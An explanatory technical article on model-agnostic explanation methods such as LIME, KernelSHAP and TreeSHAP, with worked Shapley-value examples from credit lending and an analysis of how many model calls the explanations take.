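# Model-agnostic explanation methods: what they cost to run and why their output is hard to use

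## What model-agnostic explanations are and what they offer

Model-agnostic explanation methods explain a machine-learning model's predictions using only its inputs and outputs, so they work with any model. They vary the inputs, rerun the model and record how the output changes. The two best-known methods are LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) and SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations). These methods add computation and maintenance to the system around the model, and the people who receive the explanations often misread them or cannot act on them.

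Suppose a bank trains a boosted-tree model on its past loans to predict which applicants will fail to repay. A decision tree puts an applicant through a short series of yes-or-no tests (is income above £30,000? did the applicant miss a payment last year?) that ends in a number. Boosting builds hundreds of trees, fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones, and adds up their numbers. One small tree is easy to read, but a model with 500 trees, each six tests deep, can have 32,000 end values, and every applicant's score is the sum of 500 of them. Such models are common in lending and insurance. Gradient boosting, the usual form of the technique, accounted for 32% of the AI uses that firms reported in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms.

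People need different explanations of such a model depending on their role. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with an invented lending case. The loan officer wants to check whether the recommendation for one customer is justified, and might do so by looking at similar customers whom the model also approved. An applicant whom the bank has turned down wants to know which few factors to change before applying again. A bank executive cares little about either customer and wants assurance that the model generally relies on sensible factors. In *AI Explainability 360* (2021), a later paper on the same IBM software toolkit, the data scientist who builds the model has to make sure that it works properly before the bank deploys it, and so may want an explanation of its overall behaviour.

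### Inside the model or outside it

All of these people could receive a post-hoc explanation, which a separate program, the explainer, produces after the model is trained. The alternative is an interpretable model, which is simple enough for people to read directly. A local explanation covers one prediction, such as the refusal of a particular loan, while a global explanation covers the model's overall behaviour. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a paper on financial regulation, observe that local explanations matter more to customers, and global ones matter more to developers, validators and regulators.

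Explainers often produce feature attributions. A feature is one input to the model, such as income or age, and a feature attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, for how much each contributed to a prediction. For the refused applicant, the scores might be +0.09 for missed payments, +0.04 for size of loan and −0.02 for years in current job. A positive score means that the feature raised the predicted risk. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, call this the narrow problem of splitting up a single prediction. They distinguish it from the causal question of how the prediction would change if somebody intervened on the feature in the world.

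A model-agnostic explanation method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method uses its internal structure. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) classifies gradient methods and TreeExplainer, a program for explaining tree models, as model-specific. A gradient method computes how fast the output changes as each input moves by a tiny amount, which requires the derivatives inside the model. Neural networks provide these derivatives, but the output of a boosted-tree model is flat almost everywhere and jumps at each threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and useless as an explanation. TreeExplainer cannot explain neural networks because it uses the branches and thresholds of trees, which neural networks don't have.

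*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes LIME and SHAP as methods that alter particular words in a text model's input and observe how the prediction changes, whereas gradient methods use the derivatives of the output.

A model-agnostic explainer works from outside the model, so it has to use repeated trials to infer what a model-specific method can read directly from the model's internals. According to Carrillo and colleagues, this leads to long running times when the model is complex or has many features, and to explanations that vary with the sample of trial inputs. The approach is also limited in principle, because two models that return the same output for every input will get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if they compute that output differently.

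A firm that buys in its models may have no choice but to use model-agnostic methods. For example, a bank that rents a credit model from a vendor may only be able to send in applications and collect scores. A third of the AI uses in the Bank of England survey were third-party implementations.

### The case made in 2016

Lack of access to a model's internals is only one reason to use a model-agnostic method. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who had recently introduced LIME, gave five more in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They were arguing against what they saw as the prevailing solution, which was to use only models that people can read.

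They objected to readable models mainly because such models have to stay small. A model that classifies sentences as favourable or hostile has to handle a huge vocabulary and interactions such as negation, and they doubted that any short list of rules could do this accurately. If a separate program does the explaining, the builder can pick whichever model predicts best. They granted that a readable model is just as accurate in some applications. How often this is true of tabular data such as a bank's is still disputed.

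Separating the explanation from the model also lets the explanation take different forms. Someone debugging a model may need the evidence both for and against a prediction, while another user may want to know what would have happened if a feature had been different. A statistician may understand a network of probabilities, where a layperson needs a few weighted factors. People also differ widely in how much detail they tolerate. In one reported case, people found 41 rules overwhelming, while in another a user patiently went through 29,050. An explainer can produce several forms and levels of detail from the same model, whereas the builder of an interpretable model must commit to one of each in advance.

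The explanation also does not have to use the model's own inputs. Many text models turn words into long lists of numbers that readers cannot interpret, and an interpretable model trained on those numbers would be no easier to understand. A model-agnostic explainer can instead delete words from the sentence, let the model convert the rest to numbers, and report a score for each word. For images, it can switch patches of adjacent pixels on and off.

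The last two advantages arise when an organization replaces its model or considers doing so. A bank that uses a readable scorecard trains its staff on one kind of explanation and has to retrain them when it switches to another. With a model-agnostic explainer, it can replace boosted trees with a neural network and loan officers will still see the same kind of bar chart. The scores in the chart may change a good deal, so the bank saves on training and screens but still has to check the new model. The bank can also use the same kind of explanation to compare its current model with a possible replacement, even if the two have nothing in common internally.

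Ribeiro and colleagues illustrated this by explaining two sentiment classifiers' predictions for the sentence "This is not bad." One classifier was a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and the other was a neural network that works from a numerical representation of the whole sentence. Both explanations were bars beside words. For the network, "not" and "bad" both received positive weight because the combination made the sentence favourable. That is reasonable, but a reader who took each bar separately would conclude that the network treats "bad" as praise.

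LIME's inventors also reported that non-expert workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, could use its explanations to pick which of two models would generalise better. This is evidence that the explanations are useful, though it comes from the inventors' own tests. Most of their examples use text and images, where the argument for model-agnostic explanations is strongest because the inputs are unreadable. The inputs to a credit model are often already readable, such as income and missed payments, so freedom of representation is less useful there, and the ease of swapping and comparing models probably matters more.

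### The difficulties its authors named

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a complex model remains hard to understand as a whole, even when its individual predictions are explained. For text, they had worked around this by choosing a small set of representative, non-redundant local explanations. They did not know how to extend the approach to images or to tabular data, which is what lenders have.

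Local explanations can also conflict, because a flexible model may use the same feature differently depending on the other features. *Machine learning explainability in finance* (Bracke, Datta and colleagues, 2019) explained a model of mortgage defaults from its inputs and outputs. The main drivers were the ones economists would expect, such as the interest rate and the size of the loan relative to the value of the property. But the explanations differed markedly between groups of loans, and the researchers had to cluster the explanations to get a usable description of the model. A loan officer who learned from one case how the model treats interest rates could easily be wrong about the next.

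The 2016 paper conceded that a black box may be unacceptable or even illegal in domains that require exact explanations for legal or ethical reasons, and approximating its behaviour does not change that. It also accepted that interpretable models may be preferable where a small number of carefully built features gives the same accuracy.

The remaining difficulty was making explanations actionable, by which they meant letting a user's reaction to an explanation change the model. An expert can correct part of a model directly if its parts are visible. For black boxes, they had shown only that people could use explanations to find and remove bad features, and they left anything more powerful to later research. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that explanations still rarely influence real workflows, and that people often generate them and then discard them.

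### The main families of methods

LIME is a local surrogate method. A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the opaque one, and LIME fits a new surrogate around each case to be explained, using slightly altered copies of that case. Surrogates for the whole model are an older idea; Craven and Shavlik were extracting decision trees from trained neural networks in 1996.

Shapley-based scores use a rule from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among the players. In a model explanation, the players are the features, and a feature's score is its average contribution to the prediction over all the combinations of other features it could join. Štrumbelj and Kononenko applied the rule to classifiers in 2010, and Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP in 2017.

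Permutation importance is a global method, so it cannot explain an individual decision, such as why one applicant was refused. As *Explainability in machine learning* (Cickovic and Serafino, 2026) describes it, the explainer randomly shuffles the values of one feature and measures how much accuracy the model loses. This requires the true outcomes as well as the predictions.

Partial dependence plots, which Friedman introduced in 2001, show how the model's average prediction changes as one feature varies. The average can hide opposite effects in different cases, so in 2015 Goldstein and colleagues proposed drawing a separate line for each case. Both kinds of plot set the feature to values that may not fit the rest of the case, such as a very large loan with a tiny monthly repayment. Accumulated local effects plots, which Apley and Zhu introduced in 2016, reduce this problem by dividing the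 feature's range into short intervals, measuring how the prediction changes across each interval for the cases that fall within it, and adding up the changes.

Anchors, a 2018 method from the team that developed LIME, explains a prediction with a rule instead of scores. An anchor for a refused loan might be that an applicant with two missed payments and no savings will almost always be refused, whatever their other features. The reader learns when the explanation applies, which a list of scores does not show.

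A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote an example in which a lender refuses an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. Counterfactuals come closer than any other family of explanations to answering the applicant's own question, and Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that they may suit laypeople better than a technical account.

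### How widely people use them

Figures on use are incomplete and rarely separate model-agnostic methods from the rest. In the Bank of England's survey of November 2024, 81% of the firms using AI used some explanation method, 72% used feature importance and 64% used SHAP. The SHAP figure presumably includes versions written specifically for tree-based models. But when Dhaini and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in language processing between December 2023 and September 2024, 73% were not very satisfied with the explanation methods they had. In medicine, *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes SHAP as widely used and often considered the "gold standard" for explaining individual predictions.

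In the most recent of these surveys, Moshkovitz and colleagues also asked people why they chose their methods. The 34 respondents were researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Feature attribution was the most popular class, used by 70.6%, but those users were spread over 16 techniques. Just over half of the respondents had chosen a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% because it was popular, and 29.4% because of the rigorous research behind it. Three quarters said the explanations had helped them at least moderately, but 44.1% had trouble explaining the results to end users, and the same share did not know how to check whether an explanation was good. These percentages are rough because the sample was small and probably included too many enthusiasts.

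## How LIME and SHAP turn predictions into feature scores

LIME and SHAP give their results in the same form: a starting value plus one score per feature. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, where they introduced SHAP, wrote that form as

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φ_M z_M

M is the number of features. Each z is 1 if a feature keeps its value in the case being explained and 0 if that value is missing. The φs are the scores, and φ₀ is the starting value. LIME finds the φs by fitting a line to the model's behaviour around one case, while SHAP derives them from a rule for dividing a payout.

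### LIME

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) begin by choosing readable features. For a text, these are its words, each marked 1 if present and 0 if deleted.

The explainer then makes altered copies of the text. For each copy, it randomly picks how many words to keep and then which ones. It rebuilds the input in the form the model takes, calls the model and records the prediction. Copies that lose only a word or two are more informative about this particular text than copies that lose nearly everything, so each copy gets a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width, which the user sets. The weight is 1 for an identical copy and falls towards 0 as distance grows, more quickly when σ is small.

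Finally, the explainer fits a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from the 0s and 1s, with errors on heavily weighted copies counting for more. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. More formally, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the opaque model and πₓ is the weighting around the case x. L measures how unfaithful g is to f near x. It is the sum, over all the copies, of the squared difference between the outputs of f and g, multiplied by each copy's weight. Ω is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and his co-authors set it to zero for explanations of up to K words and to infinity for longer ones, which limits every explanation to K words. Finding the best K words exactly is intractable, so they approximate by picking K words with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero, and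 then refitting those K by weighted least squares.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, the top-scoring words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

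To check faithfulness, Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per review, so they knew the right answer. LIME recovered over 90% of the words these models used. This is a fairly easy test, because the models were simple and the explanations could list ten words. They also describe cases where the method must fail. A model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to the colour of the whole image, and switching patches on and off cannot reveal that. If a model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no linear explanation will be faithful.

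### LIME on tables, and its settings

For tabular data such as a loan application, LIME switches features off by drawing new values for them instead of deleting words. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) analysed the default procedure in the public code in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. LIME divides the range of each numerical feature into four bins with equal numbers of training cases. To make an altered copy of the applicant, it picks one of the four bins at random for each feature and draws a value inside that bin from a truncated bell curve. It then codes each feature as 1 if the new value is in the applicant's own bin and 0 if it isn't.

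Each score therefore applies to a range of values. A line such as "income between £18,000 and £24,000: +0.06" compares that range with all the others. The applicant's exact income within the range has no effect, but a £1 rise that crosses a boundary can change the explanation completely.

Garreau and von Luxburg examined whether LIME gives sensible answers for models that people already understand. It does for linear models, where the scores are proportional to the model's coefficients. Features that the model ignores get a score of zero, apart from sampling noise. For models that divide the input space into boxes, as decision trees do, they found artefacts that can mislead the reader. This matters for lenders that use boosted trees, because those models are built from decision trees.

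The kernel width is the hardest setting to choose. According to the LIME package's documentation, the default for tables is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features. The package weights each copy by exp(−D²/2σ²), where σ is the kernel width and D², the squared distance between the copy and the applicant, is the number of features whose bins differ. With d features, a copy that differs from the applicant in every one therefore gets a weight of exp(−d/1.125d), or 0.41, however large d is. A copy that matches in every bin gets a weight of 1, so the default makes the explanation only weakly local.

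Narrowing the kernel also causes problems. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, studied a slightly simplified version of tabular LIME. With a very wide kernel, LIME fits one straight line to the whole model. With a very narrow one, only copies that match the applicant in every bin carry any weight. Those copies are all rows of 1s, so the regression can't estimate any feature's effect and returns a constant. At some widths in between, the score of an important feature vanishes, even when the model is linear. A user who sees only the finished bar chart can't tell that this has happened.

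The LIME package makes 5,000 copies by default for tables and 1,000 for images, and with fewer copies the scores vary more from run to run. By default, it reports ten features for a table and fits the line with ridge regression, which shrinks all the coefficients a little. To help users check the fit, it also returns how much of the variation in the model's outputs the line reproduces and what the line predicts for the original case. If the line puts an applicant's risk at 35% and the model puts it at 60%, the scores don't describe the model's decision.

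### SHAP and the meaning of a missing feature

The payout that SHAP divides among the features is the difference between the model's prediction for this applicant and its prediction with no information about the applicant. To divide it, the explainer also needs the model's predictions from smaller groups of features, called coalitions, such as missed payments alone. The features in a coalition keep their real values while the explainer replaces the values of the others.

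Most models cannot process an application with blanks in it. One early approach was to retrain the model on every possible subset of features. SHAP fills the blanks with values from background data, which is a sample of cases. If the sample holds 100 past applicants, SHAP evaluates missed payments alone by overwriting that feature in all 100 applications with this applicant's figure, running them through the model and averaging the outputs. For the empty coalition it overwrites nothing, and the average is the baseline prediction, φ₀, from which SHAP scores start.

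SHAP scores depend partly on the background data. Suppose the model predicts a 60% risk for an applicant. If the background is all past applicants, with an average predicted risk of 10%, the applicant's feature scores add up to 50 percentage points. If it is only refused applicants, with an average of, say, 45%, they add up to 15. The SHAP documentation suggests using the whole training set as background for small problems, and a single reference case or a handful of cluster centres for larger ones. These choices can give different scores for the same applicant and model.

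Overwriting values also produces impossible applicants. If the applicant has missed 14 monthly payments and the account age is overwritten with eight months from a background case, the edited application describes a person who cannot exist. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP to avoid this. They set the value of a coalition to the average prediction over cases that share the known values, so 14 missed payments would appear only with accounts old enough to have them. Such averages are hard to estimate, and their model-agnostic method assumes that the features are independent, which allows the simpler overwriting. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions give the same scores only if the features are independent, and features in credit data rarely are.

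### The Shapley formula, worked through

Take an invented model of default risk with three features: A is missed payments, B is credit utilisation (the share of available credit that the customer is using) and C is account age. Three features make eight coalitions. For one applicant, the average predictions are:

| Features at their real values | Predicted risk (%) |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| A | 30 |
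| B | 20 |
| C | 12 |
| A and B | 50 |
| A and C | 34 |
| B and C | 24 |
| A, B and C | 60 |

The baseline prediction is 10% and the actual prediction is 60%, so the features have 50 points to share. How much of this belongs to missed payments? On their own they raise the risk from 10 to 30, a contribution of 20 points. If the model already has the other two features, they raise it from 24 to 60, a contribution of 36. Shapley's rule is to average the contribution over every order in which the features could arrive:

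| Order of arrival | Risk before A | Risk after A | Contribution of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| B, A, C | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| C, A, B | 12 | 34 | 22 |
| B, C, A | 24 | 60 | 36 |
| C, B, A | 24 | 60 | 36 |

The contributions add up to 164, and a sixth of that is 27⅓. The same calculation gives 17⅓ for B and 5⅓ for C. The three scores sum to 50.

Listing the orders soon becomes hopeless, since ten features have 3.6 million of them. The usual formula groups together the orders in which the same coalition comes before the feature:

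φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that leaves out feature i. v(S) is the average prediction for S, and |S| is the number of features in S. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For feature A, this share is 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for B alone, 1/6 for C alone and 1/3 for B and C together. A's score is therefore 20/3 + 30/6 + 22/6 + 36/3, which is 27.3 again.

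An ordinary chart of SHAP scores shows one number per feature, without separating the feature's own effect from its joint effects with other features. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, used a second formula from game theory to separate the two, and called the results SHAP interaction values. In the loan example, the 27.3 points for missed payments split into 19.3 for the feature itself, 6 for its half of the joint effect with utilisation and 2 for its half of the joint effect with account age. Across all three features, 20 of the 50 points come from interactions.

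### Why this rule and not another

There are many ways to divide 50 points among three features. Lundberg and Lee justify Shapley's rule by proving that, among additive explanations, only the Shapley scores have three particular properties at once.

- **Local accuracy:** the starting value and the scores add up exactly to the model's prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the case gets a score of zero.
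- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are doing, its score does not fall.

An older method for tree models violates consistency. Lundberg and colleagues show this with two small trees that predict the risk of a disease from fever and cough. The training cases are divided equally among the four combinations of symptoms. The first tree gives a risk of 80 to patients with both symptoms and 0 to everyone else, so the average is 20. For a patient with both, SHAP assigns 30 points to each symptom. The second tree adds 10 points to the first tree's risk for anyone with a cough. For the same patient, SHAP then raises the score for cough to 35 and leaves fever at 30.

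The older method follows the patient's path down the tree and credits each change in the average prediction to the feature tested at that point. It gives cough 40 points in the original tree, which tests fever first, and 25 in the altered tree, which tests cough first. The score drops only because the order of the tests changed, even though cough matters more to the altered model.

The same researchers showed the original tree to 34 people on Mechanical Turk and asked them to divide the 60 points. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also how SHAP divides them. This is mild support for SHAP at best, because a symmetrical problem with two features is about the easiest possible test.

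The theorem determines a single set of scores only after someone has decided what a missing feature means. Two analysts who use different background data can both compute correct Shapley scores, with all three properties, and still give the same applicant different main reasons for a refusal.

### KernelSHAP

The formula needs the prediction for every coalition, and the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature. Twenty features have 1,048,576. KernelSHAP, the model-agnostic method that Lundberg and Lee proposed, estimates the scores from a sample of coalitions. It does so with LIME's own procedure, a weighted linear regression on 0s and 1s, but with different weights. A coalition of |S| features out of M gets the weight

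(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the line to pass exactly through the baseline prediction and the actual prediction. The weight is large for coalitions that are nearly empty or nearly full and tiny for those in the middle. With 20 features, a coalition of one feature weighs 0.05, nearly 50,000 times as much as a coalition of ten. LIME's weights instead keep falling as more features go missing.

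With three features, all six coalitions in the middle of the table have a weight of 1/3, so the regression is simple enough to do by hand. The prediction for A alone implies a score of 20 for A. The prediction for B and C together implies a score of 36, because adding A raises it from 24 to 60. The midpoint, 28, fits both best. Similarly, B gets 18, halfway between 10 and 26, and C gets 6, halfway between 2 and 10. These sum to 52, but the scores must sum to 50. Least squares subtracts the extra two points equally from the three scores, which gives the Shapley scores of 27.3, 17.3 and 5.3.

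LIME's weights give different scores. If LIME sampled each of the eight predictions equally often and used its default kernel with no shrinkage, it would give A 28.2, B 18.2 and C 5.6, on top of a starting value of 3.9. The order of the features is the same and the scores are close, but the total is 55.9, while the model's prediction is 60, so the explanation lacks local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee had this sort of discrepancy in mind when they objected that LIME's weights come from a rule of thumb.

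Software packages differ in how much of the calculation they do exactly. The R package kernelshap evaluates every coalition for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling for more than eight. The Python package SHAP by default evaluates 2,048 coalitions plus two for each feature, or 2,088 for a model with 20 features, and averages over the background data for each coalition.

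Since version 0.47, the Python package also keeps only the ten strongest features unless the user changes the setting. The rest get a score of zero, and because the total must still match the prediction, the remaining ten absorb whatever the others contributed. In a 30-feature credit model, a zero for account age may mean only that it ranked eleventh. The change is easy to miss, and it matters when comparing explanations from before and after an upgrade.

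### From single cases to a global ranking

A common way to rank features for the model as a whole is to compute SHAP scores for every case in a dataset and average the absolute values for each feature. If the signs were kept, a feature that raises the predicted risk for half the applicants and lowers it equally for the other half would average to zero.

The average doesn't show the direction of an effect, and it doesn't distinguish a large effect on a few applicants from a small effect on all of them. Suppose utilisation moves every applicant's risk by 5 points, up or down, while a past bankruptcy adds 50 points for one applicant in ten and has no effect on the rest. Both features average 5 and tie in the ranking, even though bankruptcy matters ten times as much as utilisation for the applicants who have one.

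In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) trained a model of mortality on 14,407 people and 79 features. They found that many medical test results ranked low overall but had very large effects on the predictions for a few people. Those rare effects nearly always raised the predicted risk of death. The researchers noted that there are many more ways to die abnormally early than to live abnormally long.

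They recommend a plot with one dot per person for each feature, placed according to that person's score. A rare but large effect appears as a long tail, and colour shows whether high or low values of the feature cause it. A second plot, of score against feature value, shows whether a feature's effect depends on other features. For example, among people with a systolic blood pressure of 180, the model added more risk for those who were younger, a difference that a single bar for blood pressure would hide.

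Ribeiro and colleagues select a few representative LIME explanations for a person to read, instead of averaging them. They build a table with a row for each case and a column for each word, and enter the size of each LIME score. A word's importance is the square root of its column total. The program picks cases one at a time, choosing the case whose uncovered words have the highest total importance, until it reaches the number the reader has time for. This greedy selection covers at least 63% of the importance that the best possible selection would. The reader sees real cases with their explanations intact, but will miss any behaviour that none of the chosen cases shows.

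### TreeSHAP

Averaging over a whole dataset requires explaining every case, which can be impractical with KernelSHAP. TreeSHAP, an algorithm Lundberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes exact SHAP scores for decision trees and sums of trees. The TreeExplainer program runs it.

TreeSHAP works from the tree's tests and thresholds, so it doesn't need to try out altered inputs. When a test uses a feature in the coalition, the algorithm follows the branch that the case being explained would take. Otherwise, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. In the original fever-and-cough tree, if a patient is known to have a fever but the cough is unknown, half the weight goes to the end value of 80 and half to 0, so the value of that coalition is 40.

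Doing this separately for every coalition would still take exponential time. TreeSHAP instead passes through the tree once and tracks the proportion of all coalitions that would reach each end point. It keeps a separate count for each coalition size because the weights in Shapley's formula depend on size. For a boosted model, it repeats this for every tree and adds up the scores, which is valid because the Shapley scores for a sum of trees equal the sum of each tree's scores.

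The method therefore needs the thresholds, the end values and the number of training cases at each branch, so it is model-specific even though it shares a name and a formula with KernelSHAP. A bank that rents its model from a vendor and has no access to these values must use sampling instead.

Besides sampling error, TreeSHAP and KernelSHAP scores can differ because the two methods may define a missing feature differently. According to the SHAP documentation, TreeExplainer uses the branch counts only if the user supplies no background data. With background data, it overwrites values much as KernelSHAP does. The documentation suggests supplying 100 to 1,000 cases. TreeExplainer's two modes can therefore give the same applicant different scores.

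The units of the scores may also change. For classifiers built with XGBoost, a popular boosting package, TreeExplainer explains the log-odds unless set otherwise. The log-odds here is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of default to the probability of repayment. On that scale, the applicant's move from 10% to 60% is an increase of 2.6, so the scores sum to 2.6 instead of 50 percentage points. TreeExplainer can explain probabilities only in the mode that uses background data.

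## How many model calls an explanation takes

A model with 50 features has 2^50 coalitions, or about 1.1 quadrillion. At a million model calls a second, evaluating each coalition once would take almost 36 years, so KernelSHAP evaluates a sample. By default, the SHAP package samples 2,048 coalitions plus two per feature, which comes to 2,148 for this model.

Each coalition takes one model call for every row of background data, because the explainer averages the model's predictions over all the rows, as ModelOriented's *Kernel SHAP*, the manual page of an R package, sets out. With 100 background rows, one explanation therefore takes

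2,148 coalitions × 100 rows = 214,800 model calls

The prediction itself took one call. LIME makes 5,000 by default for a table, because each of its altered copies is a single row.

How long 214,800 calls take depends on the model. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (Tolay, 2026) reports an XGBoost model that scored 5,000 cases in four milliseconds on a Windows PC. At that speed, the calls would take less than a fifth of a second. A rented model that answers each network request in ten milliseconds would take about 21 seconds if each request covered one coalition with all its background rows, and about 36 minutes if the vendor accepted only one application per request.

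Users can easily include too much background data by accident. InterpretML's Python tutorial *Shapley Additive Explanations* passes in all 455 training cases of a small breast-cancer dataset, and the software warns that this could slow it down. The dataset has 30 features, so each explanation would take 959,140 calls at the SHAP default. The R package kernelshap uses 200 background rows by default, so even a model with eight features needs about 51,000 calls per explanation.

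Cutting the background from 100 rows to 10 cuts the number of model calls for an explanation tenfold, but it also changes the baseline prediction from which the scores start. *WebSHAP* (Wang and Chau, 2023) goes further so that KernelSHAP can run in a web browser. Its demonstration explains a loan model with 16 features and replaces each missing value with that feature's median in the training data, so each coalition takes one call. The program also skips any feature whose value already equals its replacement, since its score must be zero, and each skipped feature halves the number of possible coalitions. The drawback is that every applicant is compared with a single composite of medians, which may not resemble any real applicant.

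### Choosing coalitions better

Using fewer coalitions doesn't change the baseline, but it makes the scores noisier. Sampling error falls roughly with the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes about four times as many calls. Much of the research since 2017 has focused on getting more accurate scores from the same number of calls.

Paired sampling is both the biggest and the simplest improvement to KernelSHAP's sampling. The explainer evaluates each sampled coalition together with its complement, the set of features that the coalition leaves out. Researchers had long known that this works well, and *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) explained why.

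Suppose missed payments and high credit utilisation together add 12 points of risk beyond their separate effects. Shapley's rule gives each feature half, or 6 points. Subtracting the complement's prediction from the coalition's leaves a contribution from the joint effect of +12 if the coalition contains both features, −12 if it contains neither, and 0 if it contains one. Adding 6 points for each feature present and subtracting 6 for each one absent gives the same totals. A linear function with the Shapley scores as its coefficients therefore fits the differences perfectly, and the joint effect adds no error.

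That argument is exact when no more than two features interact at a time. Fumagalli and colleagues proved more generally that, for any model, KernelSHAP with paired sampling returns the same scores as fitting a polynomial with a term for every feature and every pair. With 50 features that polynomial has 1,275 terms, but paired sampling avoids having to estimate the pair terms. Their method, PolySHAP, adds terms for larger groups, which improved the estimates in their experiments. But PolySHAP needs more sampled coalitions than terms. Including every group of three would bring the total to 20,875 terms, far more than the default number of sampled coalitions, so the user has to choose which groups to include.

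Another improvement changes how often coalitions of each size are sampled. With 50 features, sampling by the original KernelSHAP weights picks coalitions of one feature about 13 times as often as coalitions of 25. Leverage SHAP, which Musco and Witter introduced in 2025, samples every size equally often. *RelShap* (2026) explains that the regression then reweights the sampled coalitions to correct for this change. Unlike KernelSHAP, Leverage SHAP guarantees that, with high probability, a sample not much larger than the number of features gives a linear fit nearly as good as the best possible one for all 2^50 coalitions. That fit can still be poor if the features interact strongly.

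RegressionMSR, also from 2025, fits boosted trees to the sampled coalitions, computes the trees' Shapley scores exactly, and then corrects for the trees' errors. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, it was among the four most accurate estimators in a 2025 benchmark, along with Leverage SHAP, KernelSHAP and permutation sampling, which adds features one at a time in random orders. Witter helped write the benchmark and develop both RegressionMSR and Leverage SHAP, so an independent comparison would be useful.

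The newest estimator, from December 2026, builds on a formula that Guillermo Owen published in 1972. In this formula, the Shapley score is what a feature adds on average when every other feature is included with some probability, averaged again over all probabilities from 0 to 1. *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, Parilina and Zhao, 2026) combines the formula with sampling by coalition size and reports that this takes much less computation. However, the paper proves that its estimator is unbiased for a semivalue, one of a broader class of averages whose scores need not add up to the prediction. This semivalue gives more weight to the smallest and largest coalitions, whereas the Shapley score gives every size the same total weight. Some of the reduction in computation may therefore come from computing a slightly different score.

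Better sampling can cut the number of model calls by a factor of four to six. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) counted the evaluations that several samplers needed to reach the same accuracy on three tabular datasets with 12 to 96 features. Plain KernelSHAP needed 1,200 to 2,000, KernelSHAP with paired sampling needed 250 to 1,000, and the best version of permutation sampling needed 200 to 500. A reduction of that size is useful, but it would still leave tens of thousands of calls for an explanation that takes 214,800.

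### When exact scores are feasible

An explainer that can read the model's internals may not need to sample at all. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues worked out which models allow this in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025). They distinguish problems that can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, from NP-hard problems, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method and most computer scientists think none exists.

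Exact explanations are feasible to compute for linear regressions, single decision trees and sums of trees if the explainer overwrites missing features with background values or with one reference case, though overwriting can create impossible applicants. If the explainer instead averages over cases that share the known values, as Lundberg and Lee's definition requires, computing exact explanations for the same models is NP-hard when the background is made of real cases.

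The amount of computation also depends on the form of the model's output. TreeSHAP can explain a boosted credit model one tree at a time because the model's score is a sum over its trees. If the trees vote and the model outputs only the winning class, that result is not a sum over the trees, and computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard.

Marzouk and colleagues also proved that exact scores are hard to compute for several kinds of neural network, even in the simplest setting, with a single reference case. These are worst-case results, so computing exact scores may still be feasible for a particular small network. But a bank should not expect exact scores for neural networks in general, even if its vendor hands over the full details of the model.

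Exact scores have since become easy to compute for a few more kinds of model. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) gives an algorithm for computing them exactly for tensor networks, which represent a very large table of numbers as many small linked arrays. When the arrays form a chain, parallel processors can compute the scores very quickly. The paper also identifies width, the number of units in a layer, as a central obstacle to computing exact scores for binarized neural networks, whose weights take only two values.

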